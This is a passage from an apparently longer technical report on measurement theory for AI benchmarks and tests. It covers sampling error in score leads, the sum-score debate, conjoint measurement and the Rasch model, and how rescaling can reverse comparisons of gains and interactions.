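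A tester can score algebra and geometry separately and see whether the same system leads on both. The result depends on how the skills are divided, since a system that leads on geometry as a whole may still be worse at questions about circles. When systems that are good at one skill are usually good at the others, those that swap places between skills will mostly be systems with similar total scores.

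### How much of a lead is luck

Even when a test involves only one skill, luck can change the order. For a score of 60 on 100 independently drawn questions, the standard error described earlier is, in points,

√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9

To halve it in percentage points, the tester would need 400 questions.

To rank two test takers, the tester needs to know the error in the difference between their scores. Suppose one system scores 60 and another scores 55. If each answered its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, which is larger than the lead. The standard error is usually smaller when both systems answer the same questions, because then only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the lead.

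Suppose the first system solved 15 questions that the second failed, and the second solved 10 that the first failed. If each system were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 25 questions, one would lead by at least 5 points about 42% of the time, so a lead of 5 is weak evidence of a real difference. In the comparison that opened the report, the first system scored 60 and the second scored 40. If the second solved 15 questions that the first failed, the first must have solved 35 that the second failed. With equal chances on each of those 50 questions, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

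These calculations assume that each question is a separate draw. Groups of related questions make the error larger, because a system that misreads one passage may lose all the points for it at once. If 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and a system gets each group either all right or all wrong, its total is five times the number of groups it gets right. With a 0.6 chance for each group, the standard deviation is

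5 × √(20 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 11

With the design effect of 3 from the earlier example, the standard error rises from 4.9 points for independent questions to 4.9 × √3, or about 8.5 points. A ranking that looked secure with independent questions can easily become uncertain.

### The dispute over sum scores

Psychometricians mostly agree on the mathematics above, but they disagree about whether researchers should use totals, which they usually call sum scores. McNeish and Wolf started the recent round of this argument in 2020. They claimed that adding assumes parallel items, and argued that researchers wrongly treat it as arithmetic that needs no justification. In their view, a total comes from a statistical model, which needs the same evidence as any other model.

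They accepted totals for rough purposes, such as a clinician's first impression of how depressed a client is, but thought them too imprecise for rigorous research. For their six cognitive tasks, they estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that isn't error, at 0.72 for the total and 0.87 for a score with the best weights. The earlier doubt about whether those tasks share one attribute applies to these figures too.

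Widaman and Revelle replied in 2022 that adding scores doesn't assume parallel items. They thought the main question was whether the items share one dimension. If the items do, a total is often good enough, and unequal items only affect how researchers should estimate its reliability. They also defended totals because researchers who add the same items in the same way can compare their results, whereas weights estimated from one sample may not suit another. In a later comment they accused McNeish and Wolf of misrepresenting the data on the six tasks, but added that the two sides may only "disagree around the edges".

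The 2024 paper by Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom made the strongest case for the total. It used Grayson's theorem to argue that item response theory, which many psychometricians regard as the replacement for totals, justifies using them to rank people. Sijtsma and colleagues also tested whether estimated abilities are better in practice. They simulated answers from a model with unequal discriminations, so that they knew everyone's true ability, and compared how strongly it correlated with the total and with an ability estimated from the same answers. The total often had the stronger correlation, and where it did worse, the difference was always small.

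Unlike the total, the weighted sum contains all the information, but only if the tester knows the right weights. In practice, testers estimate the weights from a limited sample, and errors in those estimates can reduce the accuracy of the ranking more than weighting improves it. The same should be true of AI benchmarks when only a few dozen systems have taken them.

McNeish (2024) argued in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* that the mathematics applies to few real studies, though he had no major objection to the mathematics itself. He cited one review in which only 4% of studies used items with two possible scores, and another of 1,409 factor analyses in which only 9.5% involved a single dimension. The first figure matters less for AI benchmarks, which often mark answers right or wrong, but the second is a serious concern for any benchmark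 that covers several skills.

McNeish also stressed that the theorem concerns averages and distributions, while clinicians and teachers make decisions about individuals. In a combined analysis of 25 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder, researchers set two scoring methods so that each correctly identified 80% of the people without the disorder. Plain totals then detected 48% of the people who had it, and a latent variable model detected 89%. This kind of model can also adjust each item for a person's characteristics, so unequal weights may not explain the whole difference.

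McNeish worried mainly that researchers would take the paper's defence of totals as permission to keep adding up item scores without offering evidence that the result measures anything in particular. Reviews have repeatedly found that most researchers who add up item scores offer no such evidence.

Mislevy (2024) thought the title of his paper, *Are Sum Scores a Great Accomplishment of Psychometrics or Intuitive Test Theory?*, posed a false choice. He compared adding up scores to the everyday belief that a thrown ball flies until its "impetus" wears off, which is wrong but works well enough for playing with a dog. A physicist can use the same shortcut while knowing when it will fail. Likewise, using a total is scientific if the user knows which conditions justify it, and intuitive if they add up the scores because everyone does. Mislevy still saw a need for more complex models where a total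 would hide the pattern of interest, as it does with algebra and geometry.

In their rejoinder, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom agreed that researchers should normally show that an item response model fits before they use a total, though they thought a total could still be a useful predictor without a fitting model. They conceded that these models usually don't fit well when someone tests their assumptions seriously. They argued that if users tolerate some misfit for practical purposes, both totals and estimated abilities are justified. They also preferred totals because they are transparent. A pupil can understand one point per question, but would have good reason to protest if they learned after the exam that some questions had counted for more. Many decisions, such as whether to pass a student or hire an applicant, need only a few broad categories.

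The concession weakens the case for totals, because Grayson's theorem guarantees nothing when its conditions are false. How much this matters depends on why a model fits badly. The Rasch model may fit badly because the questions differ in discrimination, and the model with varying discriminations may fit badly because the success curves have a different shape. Neither problem affects the theorem, which allows any curve that never falls. But a second skill or a group of near-duplicate questions violates its conditions. A tester who reports only that "the model fits poorly" hasn't said which of these problems the test has.

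Koopman, Zijlstra and van der Ark point out that the theorem's conditions have observable consequences, so testers can look directly for the harmful kinds of misfit in the answers. For example, test takers with higher scores on the rest of the test shouldn't do worse on any item, apart from chance variation. But a test of algebra and geometry could pass this check if most systems that are good at one are good at the other, and its ranking of Systems 1 and 2 would still depend on its mix of questions.

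## Testing whether score differences are equal intervals

In the United States, value-added models judge schools and teachers by how far their pupils' test scores rise. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, points out that these models need a rise from 15 to 20 to represent the same gain in achievement as a rise from 25 to 30. If the gains differ, a teacher whose pupils start with low scores may look better than a colleague only because of the scale the testers chose. Ranking the pupils correctly wouldn't solve this problem, because many different scales produce the same ranking.

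A ruler is easy to check for equal intervals. A piece of wood that fills the space between the 15 and 20 centimetre marks should also fill the space between 25 and 30. Nobody can physically lay one pupil's gain in arithmetic against another's. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory, conjoint measurement, that allows a similar comparison using only information about which of two outcomes is greater.

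### How conjoint measurement works

The theory applies when two factors jointly produce an outcome that people can put in order. On a test, the factors are the test taker's ability and the item's easiness, which is its difficulty with the sign reversed. The outcome is the chance of a correct answer. Luce and Tukey asked when it is possible to give every test taker a number f and every item a number g so that

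a is more likely to solve p than b is to solve q exactly when f(a) + g(p) > f(b) + g(q)

Suppose three AI systems attempt three programming questions so many times that their success rates are known almost exactly.

| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

One condition for an additive scale is independence, which means that the systems rank in the same order on every question and the questions rank in the same order for every system. This table meets the condition because the rates rise along every row and down every column. But independence shows only that abilities and questions are ordered, so an ability whose successive differences are of different kinds could also meet it.

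Double cancellation is a stricter condition. B solves question 1 more often than A solves question 2 (0.25 against 0.20), and C solves question 2 more often than B solves question 3 (0.65 against 0.60). If the table had an additive scale, then

f(B) + g(1) > f(A) + g(2)

f(C) + g(2) > f(B) + g(3)

Adding the two lines and cancelling f(B) and g(2), which appear on both sides, gives

f(C) + g(1) > f(A) + g(3)

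So if an additive scale existed, C would solve question 1 more often than A solves question 3. But C's rate is 0.40 and A's is 0.50, so no additive scale exists. Taking logarithms, squaring the rates or applying any other transformation that keeps their order won't change this, because the argument depends only on their order.

We can make the same argument in terms of trade-offs. B's lead over A more than makes up for having to solve question 1 instead of the easier question 2. C's lead over B more than makes up for having to solve question 2 instead of the still easier question 3. Together, the two leads should therefore make up for having to solve question 1 instead of question 3, but they don't.

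If A's rate on question 3 were 0.35 instead of 0.50, the table would pass, and an additive scale would exist. For example, we could give systems A, B and C abilities of 0, 3 and 8 and the questions easiness values of 0, 2 and 6. The nine sums would be in the same order as the nine success rates. On this scale, C leads B by 5 and B leads A by 3.

Other numbers also work. Abilities of 0, 3 and 102, with easiness values of 0, 2 and 100, put the nine sums in the same order, but C now leads B by 99. Every additive scale for this table makes C's lead over B larger than B's lead over A, but the table doesn't show how much larger. So passing double cancellation on a small table doesn't by itself produce an interval scale. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite set of comparisons fixes the scale. This depends on ties, which are cases where two combinations have exactly the same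 effect.

Luce and Tukey guaranteed enough ties by assuming solvability. For any two systems and any question, there must be a possible question that the second system solves exactly as often as the first solves the original. The same must hold with the roles of systems and questions exchanged. No real test has enough questions for this, so solvability is an idealisation about the levels that ability and difficulty could take. Narens and Luce call such axioms structural, unlike necessary axioms, which must be true whenever an additive scale exists.

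We can use ties to mark out equal steps in ability. We choose two questions, one slightly harder than the other, and find a system B that solves the harder question exactly as often as system A solves the easier one. B's lead over A exactly offsets the extra difficulty. We then find a system C that solves the harder question exactly as often as B solves the easier one, and so on. These systems are evenly spaced in ability, like the marks made by laying one rod down repeatedly. The Archimedean condition requires that enough of these steps will pass any given level of ability, so no system can be infinitely better than another.

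Johnston (1966), in *The Conjoint Measurement Problem*, sets out Luce and Tukey's original axioms. They are solvability, double cancellation, the Archimedean condition and a requirement that the outcomes form a consistent order. Independence isn't on the list because it follows from the others. Luce and Tukey proved that when the axioms hold, suitable numbers f and g exist, and that any other suitable pair has the form

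f′ = s × f + k and g′ = s × g + c

where s is positive. Both factors are therefore on interval scales, each with its own arbitrary zero, and they share a unit. Two gaps in ability are equal if each makes up for the same gap in difficulty.

This definition of equality depends on the choice to write the combined effect as a sum. For example, momentum is the product of mass and velocity, and someone who could only tell which of two moving bodies had more momentum could use the theory to construct scales for mass and velocity. The mass scale would give the logarithm of mass, because logarithms turn products into sums, so equal steps on it would be equal ratios of mass. A product rule would fit the same comparisons of momentum equally well, so a tester who talks about equal intervals of ability should say that they are intervals on the additive scale.

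*Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (Michell, 2000) describes an experiment that could test for a quantity in this way. Suppose performance on some task depends only on ability and motivation. Ann at medium motivation performs exactly as well as Ben at low motivation, so the step from low to medium motivation makes up for Ben's lead in ability. Cara at medium motivation performs exactly as well as Ben at high motivation, so the step from medium to high makes up for Cara's lead over Ben. If ability and motivation are quantities that combine by addition, Ann at high motivation must perform exactly as well as Cara at low motivation. The experimenter can check this prediction without first measuring ability or motivation.

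### The Rasch model as a sum

The Rasch model already has the required form. With easiness in place of difficulty, it is

log-odds of success = ability + easiness

The log-odds rise with the chance of success, so the chances are in the same order as the sums. A table of exact Rasch probabilities therefore passes independence, double cancellation and every longer condition of the same type. According to *A multidimensional model to facilitate within person comparison of attributes*, the psychologist Hubert Brogden showed this in 1977 and found that models with varying discrimination do not satisfy the axioms.

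Independence fails for the two items used earlier, with discriminations of 0.5 and 2, because which of them is harder depends on who answers them.

Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, presented the Rasch model as a practical version of Luce and Tukey's theory of conjoint measurement. The original theory deals with exact orderings and doesn't account for error, so a single reversed comparison, even an accidental one, counts against it. The Rasch model predicts probabilities, and a statistician can calculate how far real answers should stray from them. The model also specifies that success rates should be rescaled as log-odds, while conjoint measurement leaves the choice open. Perline and colleagues concluded that when the model holds, it measures people and items on interval scales with a common unit.

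### What a good fit establishes

Michell disagreed with the usual practice of fitting a model and then calling its estimates measurements. In his 2000 paper, he called psychometrics a pathological science because, he argued, the field had accepted the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantitative without seriously testing it, and had then ignored or disguised that failure. He thought psychometricians should have been using conjoint measurement to test the hypothesis, but had paid little attention to the theory since 1964.

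Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accepted that this criticism applies to classical test theory, whose central equation is true by definition and so can't be tested. They rejected it for item response theory. They replied that the Rasch model is conjoint measurement with an allowance for error, and that Michell was therefore attacking a version of the theory he recommended. They also pointed out that researchers routinely test these models and often reject them. Each test checks several assumptions at once: that ability is a quantity, that only one ability matters, and that the success curves have a particular shape. A poor fit therefore can't show which assumption is wrong, but they thought this was true of testing in any science.

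Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that a scientist who trusts the other assumptions can blame a failure on the remaining one, but that psychometricians never blame the assumption that the attribute is quantitative. The six textbooks he examined explained poor fit by extra abilities, unequal discrimination or dependence between answers, and never by the possibility that the attribute wasn't quantitative. Test developers also drop items that fit badly. If they do this until the rest fit, the good fit of the remaining items is weak evidence for anything.

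Michell also gave evidence for his claim that a model can fit when there is no quantity to measure. In a 1994 study, he had ordered a set of attitude statements by their meaning. The answers fitted a strict model of ordered attitudes almost perfectly, and he reasoned that a looser model that allowed for error would probably fit them too. He also cited other researchers' finding that the Rasch model fitted answers to items based on Jean Piaget's theory of child development, which describes an order of stages but no amounts.

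These examples show that a good fit can't prove that an ability is a quantity. It can still be evidence if the model makes a risky prediction. For example, a researcher could use a theory to predict the difficulty of new items, publish the predictions, and then test whether the items fit without removing any. A good fit in that test would be much stronger evidence than a good fit among items kept after a long selection process.

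Borsboom and Mellenbergh make another argument that seems harder for Michell to answer. Michell believes attributes exist whether or not anyone measures them. If so, ability could be a quantity without combining additively with difficulty. They imagine an item on which some very intelligent people give a more complicated answer than the one the tester marks as correct. That item might be harder than another for intelligent people and easier for everyone else, which violates independence. Success on it could still rise with intelligence, and intelligence could still be a quantity. They add that the slopes of two success curves can differ by any amount, so exactly equal slopes would be a remarkable coincidence.

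Conjoint tests are therefore weaker evidence for or against equal intervals than either side would like. For example, the items in the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied differ in discrimination, so we shouldn't expect the answers to have an additive structure. This doesn't show that the models' safety is only ordered, but anyone who claims equal intervals on such a benchmark needs support from something other than conjoint measurement.

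Other researchers doubt that the Rasch model is a form of conjoint measurement, and the psychologist Andrew Kyngdon argued against the idea in 2008. Borsboom and Mellenbergh themselves describe an important difference between the two. Conjoint measurement builds a scale from observed relations, while the Rasch model concerns relations between chances of success, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement Theory*, a recent textbook chapter, still calls the lack of empirical foundations for psychological measurement the "Mr. Hyde" of psychometrics.

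### Whether the intervals come from the error

Michell's 2004 paper also raised a puzzle about item response models. He used a description of the Rasch model by the psychologist J. P. Sutcliffe, in which a test taker's momentary capability is

capability = ability + random error

and the answer is correct if capability is at least as great as the item's difficulty. If the errors follow a particular bell-shaped distribution called the logistic, this gives exactly the Rasch formula.

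Suppose three systems with abilities of 0.5, 1 and 2 attempt an item of difficulty 0. With ordinary Rasch errors, their chances of success are 0.62, 0.73 and 0.88, and we can calculate the distances between their abilities from these chances. If the errors shrink to a tenth of their size, all three chances are above 0.99 and hard to tell apart. With no errors, every system solves the item every time, so the tester learns only that all three abilities are at least 0.

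Without error, each test taker would solve every item on a test up to some level of difficulty and fail all the harder ones. Psychologists call this pattern a Guttman scale. It shows the order of test takers and items but not the distances between them.

This is paradoxical because reducing error normally improves measurement, as when someone measures a plank with a steadier hand. But removing all the error from a test would also remove the intervals. Michell concluded that psychometricians get their quantities from the assumed shape of the errors, the part of the model they know least about.

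The assumed shape of the error distribution matters if there is only one item, because it can change which of two gaps in ability is larger. Suppose three systems solve an item with chances of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. If the errors are logistic, the gaps between their abilities are 1.39 and 1.56, so the second is larger. If the errors follow the normal distribution, another bell-shaped curve, the gaps are 0.84 and 0.80, so the first is larger. The two models use different units, so the gaps can be compared only within each model.

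A second item can settle the question. Suppose the logistic model is true and the same systems attempt an item 2 units harder.

| Item | Chances of success | Gaps if errors are logistic | Gaps if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 | 1.39 and 1.56 | 0.84 and 0.80 |
| Harder | 0.12, 0.35, 0.72 | 1.39 and 1.56 | 0.80 and 0.97 |

Both items give the same gaps if the errors are logistic, but if the errors are normal, which gap is larger depends on the item. So if the errors have the same shape on both items, they can't be normal. The shape can therefore be partly tested. But the two curves are so similar that telling them apart would take a very large number of answers, and the test fails if each item is allowed its own shape. Michell agrees that if nobody knows the shape of the errors, the answers establish only order unless the cancellation conditions hold.

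Another reply is that the randomness isn't error in the ordinary sense. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that a realistic theory has to relate ability to the probability of a correct answer, since almost no psychological test fits a Guttman scale. On this view, a 0.73 chance of answering correctly is a fact about how a person with a given ability responds to a given item. An atom's chance of decaying within an hour is likewise a property of the atom, not a mistake in physicists' instruments. Physicists estimate the decay rate from random events, and without the randomness there would be no rate to estimate.

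This reply depends on whether a test taker's answers really vary. Perline and colleagues note that nobody can give a person the same item many times and get independent answers. Instead, they estimate the chance of success from the proportion of people with the same total score who get the item right. A proportion of 0.73 could mean that each person has a 0.73 chance, or that 73% of them would always succeed and the rest would always fail. In the second case, the variation comes from differences between people that the model leaves out. Michell argues that any answers that fit a model with random error will also fit some model without it, although that model may have to include several abilities.

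A developer can run a language model on the same question hundreds of times and see whether its success rate is near 0.73 or near 0 or 1. The developer can often use a setting to reduce or remove the randomness in the language model's choice of words. If the system always gives the same answer, its chance of success on each question is 0 or 1, with none of the intermediate chances that the statistical model uses. Its estimated ability would then depend on how its right and wrong answers are spread over questions of similar difficulty, and the "error" would mostly be differences between those questions.

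Michell is right that the intervals come from variation in the answers, but this doesn't make them fictitious. They could be as sound as decay rates in physics if the variation has the same form across many items and test takers. The Rasch model assumes that it does, and the cancellation conditions are one way to test this.

### Tests on real answers

Perline and colleagues checked the conditions on two data sets. The first came from the records of 490 people released from American prisons. It had nine yes-or-no items, such as whether the person had recently been employed, that the parole board used to predict who would violate parole. The second came from 1,094 Danish military recruits who had taken a subtest of an intelligence test. Rasch had used the recruits' answers as an example of a satisfactory fit.

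For each data set, they grouped people by total score and calculated the share of each group that scored 1 on each item or set of items. They then examined every table of three groups and three items. Double cancellation can run along either diagonal. Along one diagonal it follows automatically if the rows and columns are in order, so only the other diagonal provides a serious test.

| | Parole records | Danish recruits |
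|---|---|---|
| Items | 9 | 16, pooled into 7 sets |
| Tables where the serious test applied | 2,916 | 5,586 |
| Failures | 690 (24%) | 625 (11%) |

For comparison, Perline and colleagues cited an earlier study of how loud people find sounds played to both ears, in which the failure rates were between 0.2% and 2.6%. The parole records clearly had a high failure rate. Perline and colleagues were right that the recruits' answers were more consistent with an additive model, but their 11% failure rate is still more than four times the highest rate in the loudness study. The researchers had no way to calculate how many failures chance alone would produce, so we can't tell from either percentage whether the underlying attribute is additive.

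The parole records also show a failure of independence, in which the order of two items reverses between people with low and high totals. Among people with a total of 2, 51% had a 1 on the item for offences that didn't involve car theft, and 6% had a 1 on the item for prior incarcerations. Among people with a total of 6, the figures were 77% and 95%.

Some of the usual checks did not detect these problems. By the overall measure, the parole records fit the Rasch model, if anything, too well. A more specific check showed that the difficulty of six of the nine items changed between groups with low and high totals. Perline and colleagues also used a computer program that searched for the rescaling that made the data most nearly additive. Its estimates for people correlated at 0.997 with the Rasch estimates, even though the data weren't additive. So when two methods both look for an additive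 scale, their close agreement is poor evidence that one exists.

Grouping people by their totals is another problem, because it makes the test depend partly on the model it is meant to check. The grouping is justified under the Rasch model because the total contains all the information about ability. If the model is false, people with the same total may have different abilities, and the rows of the table no longer represent single levels of ability.

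Noise can produce false failures of double cancellation and hide real ones. In the table of three AI systems, double cancellation fails because 0.40 is less than 0.50. If each rate came from 50 attempts, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.10, as large as the difference. The comparison between 0.25 and 0.20 would be even less certain. With 1,000 attempts for each rate, both standard errors would be only about 0.02. But if 1,000 people took a 20-item test and were grouped by total score, the 19 totals from 1 to 19 would average about 53 people each, so each rate would come from only about 53 attempts.

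Karabatsos (2004) later proposed a general Bayesian framework for testing exact axioms on noisy data and applied it to 16 of them, including double cancellation. For tests, the basic method is to estimate the chances of success, allowing only orderings that satisfy the axioms, and then check how often the observed rates are too far from those estimates. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) extended the approach to test the whole series of cancellation conditions at once. The whole series matters because, as Perline and colleagues warned, a table can pass independence and double cancellation and still have no additive scale.

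In *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, Domingue (2014) improved the method for use with tests. He studied it with simulated answers and applied it to a reading assessment that its developers had designed to have equal intervals. Kyngdon (2011) ran a similar test on the Lexile reading programme, grouping readers by raw score and ordering the items by the difficulty that the programme predicted. The answers satisfied the cancellation conditions only after he rearranged the items in an order that conflicted with the predicted one. This was a stronger test than most because the predicted order came from a theory, not from the answers. The result counts against the predicted difficulties, but it doesn't show that reading ability isn't a quantity.

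People's reports of their emotions have done better on a related test. Junge and Reisenzein (2016) had participants compare differences in emotional intensity, and most participants' judgments passed a test for an interval scale. But most participants' direct ratings of intensity did not rise in a straight line with the scales built from those comparisons. This suggests that an attribute can pass a test for equal intervals even when the numbers people usually collect for it don't have them. That is also the main worry about raw scores.

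The preprint *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* provides the most direct evidence on sample size. It simulated answers that fitted the Rasch model to varying degrees, using tests of different lengths and spreads of difficulty. Even data from a perfect Rasch model will show some violations in the Bayesian check, so the preprint compared the violation rate in each case with the rate expected if the model were true, which it also estimated by simulation. The procedure often missed the built-in violations with 250 test takers but worked quite consistently with 1,000.

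Many exam boards could supply 1,000 test takers, but few AI benchmarks have answers from that many systems. The largest analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues covered 192 language models, fewer than the sample that proved too small in the simulations. Repeated runs, which aren't possible with people, would make each system's success rates more precise, but they wouldn't make up for a lack of systems at some levels of ability.

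A failed test for equal intervals doesn't show how badly the intervals are distorted. In his dissertation, Domingue (2012) found that fitting the Rasch model to certain data that didn't follow it squeezed the estimates together at low abilities. But when he simulated two common uses of test scores, involving schools and educational interventions, the distortions had only small effects. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* argues that the usual division between ordinal and interval scales is too blunt for such cases, and proposes that we consider instead what we have reason to believe about the sizes of the intervals. For example, a tester might be confident that one gap is between half and twice the size of another. This is much more than a ranking provides, and may be enough for the decision at hand.

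## Checking whether a conclusion survives a change of scale

Few testers have enough test takers, or a good enough theory of item difficulty, to seriously test whether a scale has equal intervals. But they can still check whether a particular conclusion depends on equal intervals by stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others, without changing the order of the scores, and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

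A driver with 100 kilometres to go saves 30 minutes by driving at 50 km/h instead of 40, but only about 14 minutes by driving at 70 instead of 60. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use this example to show that equal steps on one scale can be unequal on another. Speed and journey time are both sound physical measurements, and the fastest trip always takes the least time. Walker, in his *2024 NCME Presidential Address*, recalls experiments with rats in mazes that gave one result when researchers analysed running speed and another when they analysed the time in seconds.

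The check has four steps:

1. State the conclusion as a comparison, such as "this system's gain is larger than that one's".
2. List the order-preserving transformations that remain plausible, with a reason for each.
3. Transform the individual scores and redo the whole calculation on each scale.
4. Report whether the sign of the comparison changes, and on which scales.

Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest trying the log-odds and a similar scale based on the normal distribution for the proportion of correct answers, and the logarithm and the reciprocal for response times. It is best to list the transformations to try before seeing any results, because Ballou warns that researchers may otherwise accept as reasonable only those that leave their original estimates intact.

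The length of the list depends on the attribute. If programming ability is a quantity, the list contains the ways the tester thinks scores might relate to it. Larroulet Philippi points out that anyone who suspects a logarithmic relationship already assumes there is a quantity. If the ability is only ordered, a conclusion about it has to hold on every scale that preserves the order.

### Two conclusions that reverse

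Suppose system A improves from 20% to 40% on a benchmark, while system B improves from 80% to 95%.

| Scale | A's gain | B's gain | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 15 | A |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 1.56 | B |
| Normal-distribution scale | 0.59 | 0.80 | B |
| Logarithm of the success rate | 0.69 | 0.17 | A |
| Minus the logarithm of the failure rate | 0.29 | 1.39 | B |

A doubled its success rate, and B eliminated three-quarters of its errors. On every scale, both systems improved and B stayed ahead. But "A improved more" is true on only two of the five, so a report that says so should add "in percentage points".

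The answer can change because the two gains cover separate parts of the scale, and a transformation can stretch one part more than the other. If one gain contained the other, it would be larger on every order-preserving scale. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is always larger than a rise from 30% to 50% because it includes all of that rise and more.

A change of scale can also reverse which group has the higher average. Suppose the two members of group A score 1 and 9, and the two members of group B score 4 and 5. Group A has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. After taking square roots, group A's scores are 1 and 3, with a mean of 2, while group B's are 2 and about 2.24, with a mean of about 2.12. Group B now has the higher mean because square roots compress the top of the scale, which reduces the advantage of the person who scored 9.

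The order of two groups' means stays the same under any order-preserving transformation if, at every possible pass mark, at least as large a share of the higher group passes. Some members of the higher group can still score below some members of the other. If group A had scored 5 and 9 and group B 4 and 6, A's lower scorer would beat B's lower scorer and A's higher scorer would beat B's higher scorer. Both would still be true after any order-preserving transformation, so A's mean would stay higher. The original example doesn't meet the condition, because a pass mark of 4 favours group B and a pass mark of 6 favours group A.

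Even then, the size of the lead can depend on the scale. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, illustrate this with a test that has four levels, a, b, c and d. Two pupils in one group start at a and c, and two in another group start at b and c. A year later, every pupil has moved up one level. If the levels are equally spaced, the gap between the groups is unchanged. If b and c are almost the same, the gap falls from about 1.15 standard deviations to almost zero. If a and b are almost the same, and so are c and d, the gap grows from almost zero to about 1.15 standard deviations.

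Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down have the same weakness, because they compare successive gains. A system that goes from 10% to 30% to 60% gains 20 points and then 30, so its progress seems to speed up, but in log-odds it gains 1.35 and then 1.25, so it seems to slow down. The mix of easy and hard items can also make progress seem to speed up or slow down.

| Comparison | Does it survive every order-preserving scale? |
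|---|---|
| One test taker scores higher than another | yes |
| One group's mean is higher, and its distribution lies wholly above the other's | yes |
| One group's mean is higher, but the distributions cross | no |
| One gain is larger and contains the other | yes |
| One gain is larger, but the gains cover separate ranges | no |
| A change helps one system and harms another | yes |
| A change helps one system more than another | not in general |
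| Progress is speeding up | no |

### Loftus on interactions

Psychologists say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment that tests people in two conditions after 5 and 20 seconds. People in the first condition remember more at both times, and people in the second forget more between the tests. For example, recall might fall from 95% to 80% in the first condition and from 40% to 20% in the second.

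A researcher might conclude that memory is better in the first condition, that it declines with time, and that forgetting is faster in the second condition. The first two conclusions assume only that people with better stored information answer correctly more often. The third also depends on the shape of the curve linking the quality of the information to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible curves. Two preserved the third conclusion, one made the rates of forgetting equal, and one reversed their order. This example uses the percentages for systems A and B, with each system's scores in reverse order, so switching to log-odds reverses the third conclusion here too.

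For the same reason, equal losses in percentage points would not have shown that the rates of forgetting were equal. If we know that the curve gets flatter all the way up, we can conclude from equal gains in points that the higher scorer gained more of the underlying attribute. But the curves in item response models are S-shaped, steepening at first and then flattening, and Loftus shows that knowing a curve has this shape is no more useful than knowing only that it rises.

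An interaction survives any order-preserving change of scale if the effects go in opposite directions. Suppose a new prompt raises one system from 50% to 60% and lowers another from 70% to 65%. No such change can turn the fall into a rise, so the prompt's effect must depend on the system. Psychologists call this a crossover interaction. In this example, the lines cross if the graph has the systems along the bottom and a line for each prompt, but not if it has the prompts along the bottom and a line for each system. Loftus counts an interaction as a crossover if the lines cross in either graph.

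Wagenmakers and colleagues add a borderline category for cases where a change affects one system and has exactly no effect on another. Rescaling can't remove this pattern either, but it is hard to show that an effect is exactly zero, especially when scores are near 0% or 100%.

Few published interactions seem safe from a change of scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 statistically significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. Only four were clear crossovers. For almost half of the interactions, the articles reported too little for a firm classification, so the researchers judged them from graphs. None of the articles cited Loftus. The researchers also gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognised an interaction that a change of scale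 could remove.

They recommend matching to get firmer evidence. To compare forgetting in older and younger people, an experimenter could give each person enough study time to recall half of a list after an hour, then test everyone again later. Since both groups start at the same score, whichever group scores lower later has lost more on any order-preserving scale. An AI developer could likewise compare two training methods by applying each to a copy of the same model.

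Wagenmakers and colleagues argue that there may be no single proper scale for researchers to find, since an effect that is equal for two groups in a model of decision-making may be unequal in the brain activity that produces the decisions. They don't object to saying that older people forgot more words over a week, as long as nobody turns this into a claim about the underlying process.

### Teacher ratings and test-score gaps

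A slight change of scale can change a result, though some researchers expect that only a grotesque distortion would. Ballou tested this on the mathematics scores of 98,760 pupils in grades 2 to 8 in a southern US state. The testers had used a Rasch scale, on which pupils seemed to learn less each year as they got older. Ballou stretched the upper part of the scale just enough to make the median pupil's gain about the same in every grade. A graph of his scale against the original is only slightly curved.

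This mild change had a large effect on comparisons between pupils. On the original scale, a pupil who stayed at the 90th percentile between second and third grade gained 0.95 times as much as one who stayed at the 10th. On Ballou's scale, the same pupil gained 7.9 times as much. Between seventh and eighth grade, the change of scale raised the ratio from 1.13 to 2.35. A comparison of teachers by their pupils' average gains would therefore rate those with many high-scoring pupils more favourably on Ballou's scale.

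Nobody knows whether pupils learn equal amounts in every grade, but Ballou also doubts that the Rasch scale matches what people mean by an amount of learning. He showed 108 staff and graduate students in his department two sets of seven mathematics questions. One set used basic addition and subtraction, while the other included fractions, algebra and solid geometry. He asked them to imagine one pupil for each set, who could answer two of its seven questions, and to say which pupil would have to learn more mathematics to answer all seven. On the Rasch scale, both need the same increase in ability. Only 15 people gave that answer, while 47 chose the pupil with the harder set, 13 chose the other pupil and 33 said the answer was indeterminate. The poll was informal, but it supports treating Ballou's scale, which stretches the upper end, as a plausible alternative.

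Ballou also compared two ways of rating 237 fifth-grade mathematics teachers in a large district. The conventional method estimated how many points each teacher added, given the pupils' scores the year before. The other used only the order of the scores. It compared each teacher's pupils with other fifth graders who had scored similarly the year before, and counted how often the teacher's pupils did better or worse.

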